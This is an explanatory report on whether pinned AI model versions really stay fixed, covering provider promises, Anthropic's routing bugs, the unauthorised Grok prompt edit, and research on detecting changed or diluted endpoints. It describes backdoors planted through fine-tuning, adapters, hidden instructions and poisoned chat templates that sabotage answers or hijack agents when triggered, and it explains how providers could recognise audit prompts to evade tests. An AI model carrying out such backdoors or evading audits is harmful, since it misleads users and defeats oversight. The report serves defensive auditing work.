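If reviewers caught most of the backdoors in both trials, a company could reasonably trust a version that had passed its approval check. If they missed most of them, the company would do better to put that effort into limiting what any model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues already recommend such limits because they work whatever the trigger is.

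## Does a pinned name keep the served model the same?

Advice to pin a model version assumes that the name fixes how the model behaves. A customer who pins a hosted snapshot controls only the name sent with each request, and the provider decides how to handle it. A company that downloads a model holds the files itself, but if it pins only one repository, other parts of the deployment may still change.

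### What the providers promise

Of the three large providers, Anthropic describes the limits of its promise most clearly. It promises to keep the weights and configuration behind a model name fixed, but not the software around them, so the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each token from the model's probabilities) can change. Anthropic warns that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and says they are the most likely cause when customers notice a difference under an unchanged name.

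Anthropic's earlier wording had no such warning next to it. Its 2025 documentation page, *The next generation of Claude Models*, stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and "do not change", so developers could rely on stable performance.

OpenAI used to promise stable outputs as well as a stable model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user quotes a 2023 blog post in which the company said it wouldn't make changes to a pinned model "that impact the outputs". Later wording in OpenAI's API reference, from a copy hosted by the software company Apidog, is more cautious and recommends pinned versions together with the customer's own tests as the best way to get consistent results.

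Customers need to keep testing because the service behind a model name can change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. The fix was an improvement, but from 25 September a company that had approved GPT-6 Sol on the 23rd was using a service it hadn't tested.

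An OpenAI alias can also determine which model is served, not just which dated version. For example, `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, the most capable of three models that OpenAI released together.

Google promises the least, saying only that its stable Gemini models "usually" stay the same. According to the software developer Schmalbach, some Google Cloud features don't accept an alias and need a specific version such as `gemini-2.0-flash-001`.

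### What can change under a fixed name

A provider can add hidden instructions before or after the customer's text, and can run a safety filter on the request or the reply. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor alongside some agent work, and the monitor can stop a conversation for review. Making the monitor stricter or looser would change what customers get from the same weights.

A host can also quantize a model, reducing its numerical precision to save memory and money, which slightly alters its calculations. This matters most for models with published weights, because many competing companies sell access to the same model and each decides how to run it, even if the developer has fixed the weights.

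Routing and serving software can change a model's answers in subtler ways. A provider may run two identical requests on different kinds of chip, or process them alongside different numbers of other customers' requests. Either can change the rounding in the calculation. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Even an honest provider that changes nothing will therefore sometimes return different answers to identical requests.

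Someone with access to a provider's systems could use any of these layers to poison a service without changing the weights. Hidden instructions would be the easiest to misuse, since editing a sentence takes far less skill than retraining a model.

### Faulty servers at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, customers complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blamed three infrastructure bugs and denied that the company ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, because the first complaints had looked like normal variation in user feedback.

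The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ (2025) traces these faults to infrastructure, routing and the compilation of software for the chips, and reports discussion of how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms.

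The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once one of a user's requests had been misrouted, later ones were likely to be too, so some people had much worse service than the average suggests. The same model was affected far less on other companies' clouds, where the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

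Pinning a snapshot couldn't have prevented this, because the faults were in the servers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints. It took that long even though the company had full access to its own systems and many users were reporting trouble, so a deliberate change that affected only a few requests could plausibly have lasted longer.

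### An edited prompt at xAI

The change at xAI was deliberate. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person responsible, but Neowin reports that it admitted they had bypassed its review process for such changes.

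Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. After the May incident, xAI promised a team to watch for problems around the clock and began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub. Outsiders can review the published text, but they can't confirm that the running service uses it.

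Both edits affected the chatbot on X, and there is no report that they reached businesses that use Grok through its API. But they show that one insider can change a model's behaviour for the public without releasing a new version. People noticed the May edit quickly because Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations. An instruction that applied only when a rare phrase appeared would have attracted much less attention.

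### How to detect a change from outside

A customer can send the same prompts every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Each prompt needs many answers, because a model's output is partly random. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no prompt in 140 of 200 trials, and in only 100 of 200 a month later. A single "no" would be unremarkable on either day, but a fall from 70% to 50% is unlikely to be chance.

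The customer can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. They mix all 400 answers together, split them at random into two groups of 200, and record the difference between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference chance usually produces. In this example, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would give a gap of 20 percentage points.

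Real answers are longer than one word, so researchers need a way to measure how much two sets of texts differ. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers position by position and counted how often they matched. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as reduced precision, 77.4% of the time.

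In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's service for one model) against the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from those weights, some by more than a completely different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. The test didn't identify the cause, which could have been anything from lower precision to a mistake in the host's software.

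### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Later researchers made such tests cheap enough to run every hour. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and these contain far more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year.

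The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, while 34 of the 37 affected models with published weights. They set a high threshold, so they may have missed small changes, and they couldn't confirm the ones they found. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

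This method's main weakness is that most services don't return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the text. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the reply, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Because of rounding differences, the model then returns sometimes one word and sometimes the other. After even a small change to the weights, it usually returns the same word every time.

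With this test, they monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who requested the old model by its exact name got the new one. Together AI recorded the switch in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have had an untested model in production.

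Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use 800 short requests to make each "fingerprint" of an endpoint. In November 2025 they followed one version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model at several hosts. Moonshot's own service was completely stable, while nearly every new fingerprint at DeepInfra registered a change. In December another host, Parasail, confirmed that a change the researchers had detected came from moving to different hardware after a machine failed.

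A dishonest host might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, as opposed to replacing the model on every request. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for dilution. The test runs the published model locally to measure how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the host's answers. It adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as temperature, then counts the answers that still look out of place.

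When a substitute model answered about 10% of 200 requests, this test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected the main substitutes at that rate. But the new test also failed completely in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The researchers mixed in the substitute answers themselves, so these figures don't show that any host was cheating.

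| Study | Comparison | Endpoints | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Endpoint against published weights | 31 | 11 differed | Under $1 per test |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Endpoint against its own past, using token probabilities | 189 | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Endpoint against its own past, using text only | 53 | 8 changed | $0.52 a year, hourly |
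| *API-TAIL*, 2026 | Endpoint against published weights | 36 | 10 used very low precision, added their own instructions or ignored the temperature setting | Under $0.16 per test |

The ten endpoints in the last row came to light through the hosts' documentation and a short preliminary check, before the main test.

### What these tests can't detect

A customer can't tell from an alarm alone whether the cause is poisoning or a new graphics card. Nebius, one of the providers that declined to discuss specific changes, told the researchers it makes them regularly. Most alarms will probably have innocent causes, but a customer who gets one should run the approval check again and ask the provider for an explanation.

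Whether a test would detect a backdoor depends on how the attacker made it. Fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities even on unrelated prompts, so a prompt containing only the letter "x" can reveal a single training step. Adapters are harder to detect; in one small model, a step of LoRA training changed the weights only about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. If the provider's software added a hidden instruction only when a trigger appeared, all other prompts would be unaffected, so repeating ordinary prompts would never reveal the backdoor.

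A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that if audit prompts look unusual, the provider can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a different one. A request for one token after the letter "x" costs little but is easy to recognise. A customer can make its tests harder to spot by using prompts that resemble its normal traffic and sending them from its normal account.

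Some newer models rule out the cheapest tests. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities or let customers set the temperature, so both hourly methods would need adapting. Customers can still compare full answers, but that costs more.

### How a download finds its commit

A company that downloads a model can avoid these uncertainties, as long as its program gets the files it expects. The hub has to look up which commit a branch or tag currently points to, but it doesn't need to do this for a full commit hash.

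Loading a model usually takes several downloads, and a branch can move between them, as in the Diffusers timing flaw. Transformers downloads the configuration first and records which commit it came from. According to the forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the library uses that commit mainly to find files already stored on the machine. If a file isn't there, the library may request `main` from the hub again. An owner who saves new weights between the two downloads could leave the customer with an untested combination of old configuration and new weights.

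Another download function, `snapshot_download`, looks up the requested revision once and then downloads every file from that commit. This prevents mixing files from different commits, but it doesn't prevent a bad update, because `main` may already point to a poisoned commit when the download starts. Requesting the full commit hash solves both problems, whichever function the program uses.

### Parts that escape the pin

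A commit hash covers only one repository, so code in a second repository needs its own pin, which Transformers sets separately with `code_revision`. The engineer has to find the second repository, review its code, and either pin it or copy it into the company's own storage.

An adapter's repository usually gives only the name of its base model, so the base model needs its own commit hash. A tokenizer that the program loads in a separate call also needs one.

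Pinning a model can fail to preserve the original chat template in two ways. The software that serves the model may let an engineer supply a template from another file, which replaces the pinned one. Alternatively, the company may pin a converted copy of the model whose template no longer matches the original. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller GGUF files that many people run. Pinning one of these files keeps whatever template the volunteer put in it.

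### Poisoned templates across 18 models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how much damage an altered template could do without any change to the weights. They used 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to doubt them.

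In a second test, the altered templates made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. The attack worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible and less often when it was disguised. Without the trigger, no model produced the address, and accuracy on factual questions stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average.

Changing the serving software gave no protection. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. The attack's success rate differed by less than 5% on average between engines. All four run the template before the model processes the text, so they gave the model the same altered conversation.

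The attack also worked on agents, which can do more harm than a chatbot because they act on their instructions. On one benchmark, two of three models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. The third did so in only 19%, mostly because it concentrated on the user's request or ran out of space for its reasoning. Defences against prompt injection did little because they examine incoming messages and documents, not the template that sits above them. On a second benchmark, one defence more than halved the attack's success rate against one model but also stopped it from completing any normal tasks.

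Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, which they later removed. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Mir2k's attack later that year, which also relied on altered templates, showed that such attacks also happen outside research.

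They suggest extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the original developer's, which is simple for a company with a few models. They warn that doing this across a whole hub would raise too many false alarms, because many people have good reasons to customise a template. A single company can ask an engineer to explain each difference, approve the result and record its hash so that later changes stand out.

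### What a complete pin records

A useful record needs more than the version name. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, recommend storing the name with the other details of each run. They also found that 73 of 200 open-source projects never set the temperature, and so relied on a default that differs between providers and may change even when the model is pinned.

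The table gives the record for two imaginary services, a customer-support assistant that uses OpenAI's `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` and a document assistant that runs a downloaded model with an adapter on the company's own servers.

| Item | Hosted assistant | Downloaded assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full dated name, plus the company and region that serve it | Repository, full commit hash and a hash of every file |
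| Adapter | Not used here | Its own repository, commit and file hashes |
| Tokenizer | Out of the customer's control | Repository and commit, given in the call that loads it |
| Chat template | Out of the customer's control | Hash of the approved text, with reasons for any difference from the original |
| Model code | Out of the customer's control | Repository and commit of any code stored elsewhere |
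| Serving software | Version of the customer's own client library | Lock file for all packages, engine version, numerical precision and type of chip |
| Instructions and tools | The company's own text and tool definitions | The same |
| Settings | Every setting the model accepts, such as the limit on answer length | The same, including temperature |
| Baseline | Dated answers to a fixed set of prompts | The same |
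| Review | Named owner, review date and the shutdown date of 1 April 2027 | Named owner and review date |

OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for the undated name `gpt-5.1`, so choosing the dated one doesn't shorten the time available.

The hosted customer has to trust OpenAI for everything marked as out of its control. It also has to trust that the name still leads to the same weights, that every request reaches them, and that nobody has added instructions or changed the filters in a harmful way. The baseline can show that some of this trust was misplaced, but only for behaviour that the saved prompts test. If the service was already poisoned when the customer recorded its baseline, later answers will match the baseline and the comparison won't reveal the poisoning.

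A company that uses Llama or Qwen through a host can also check the served model by renting a suitable server for a few hours, running the published weights and comparing the answers with the host's. Customers of GPT or Claude don't have the weights, so they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones or with those from the same model on another cloud.
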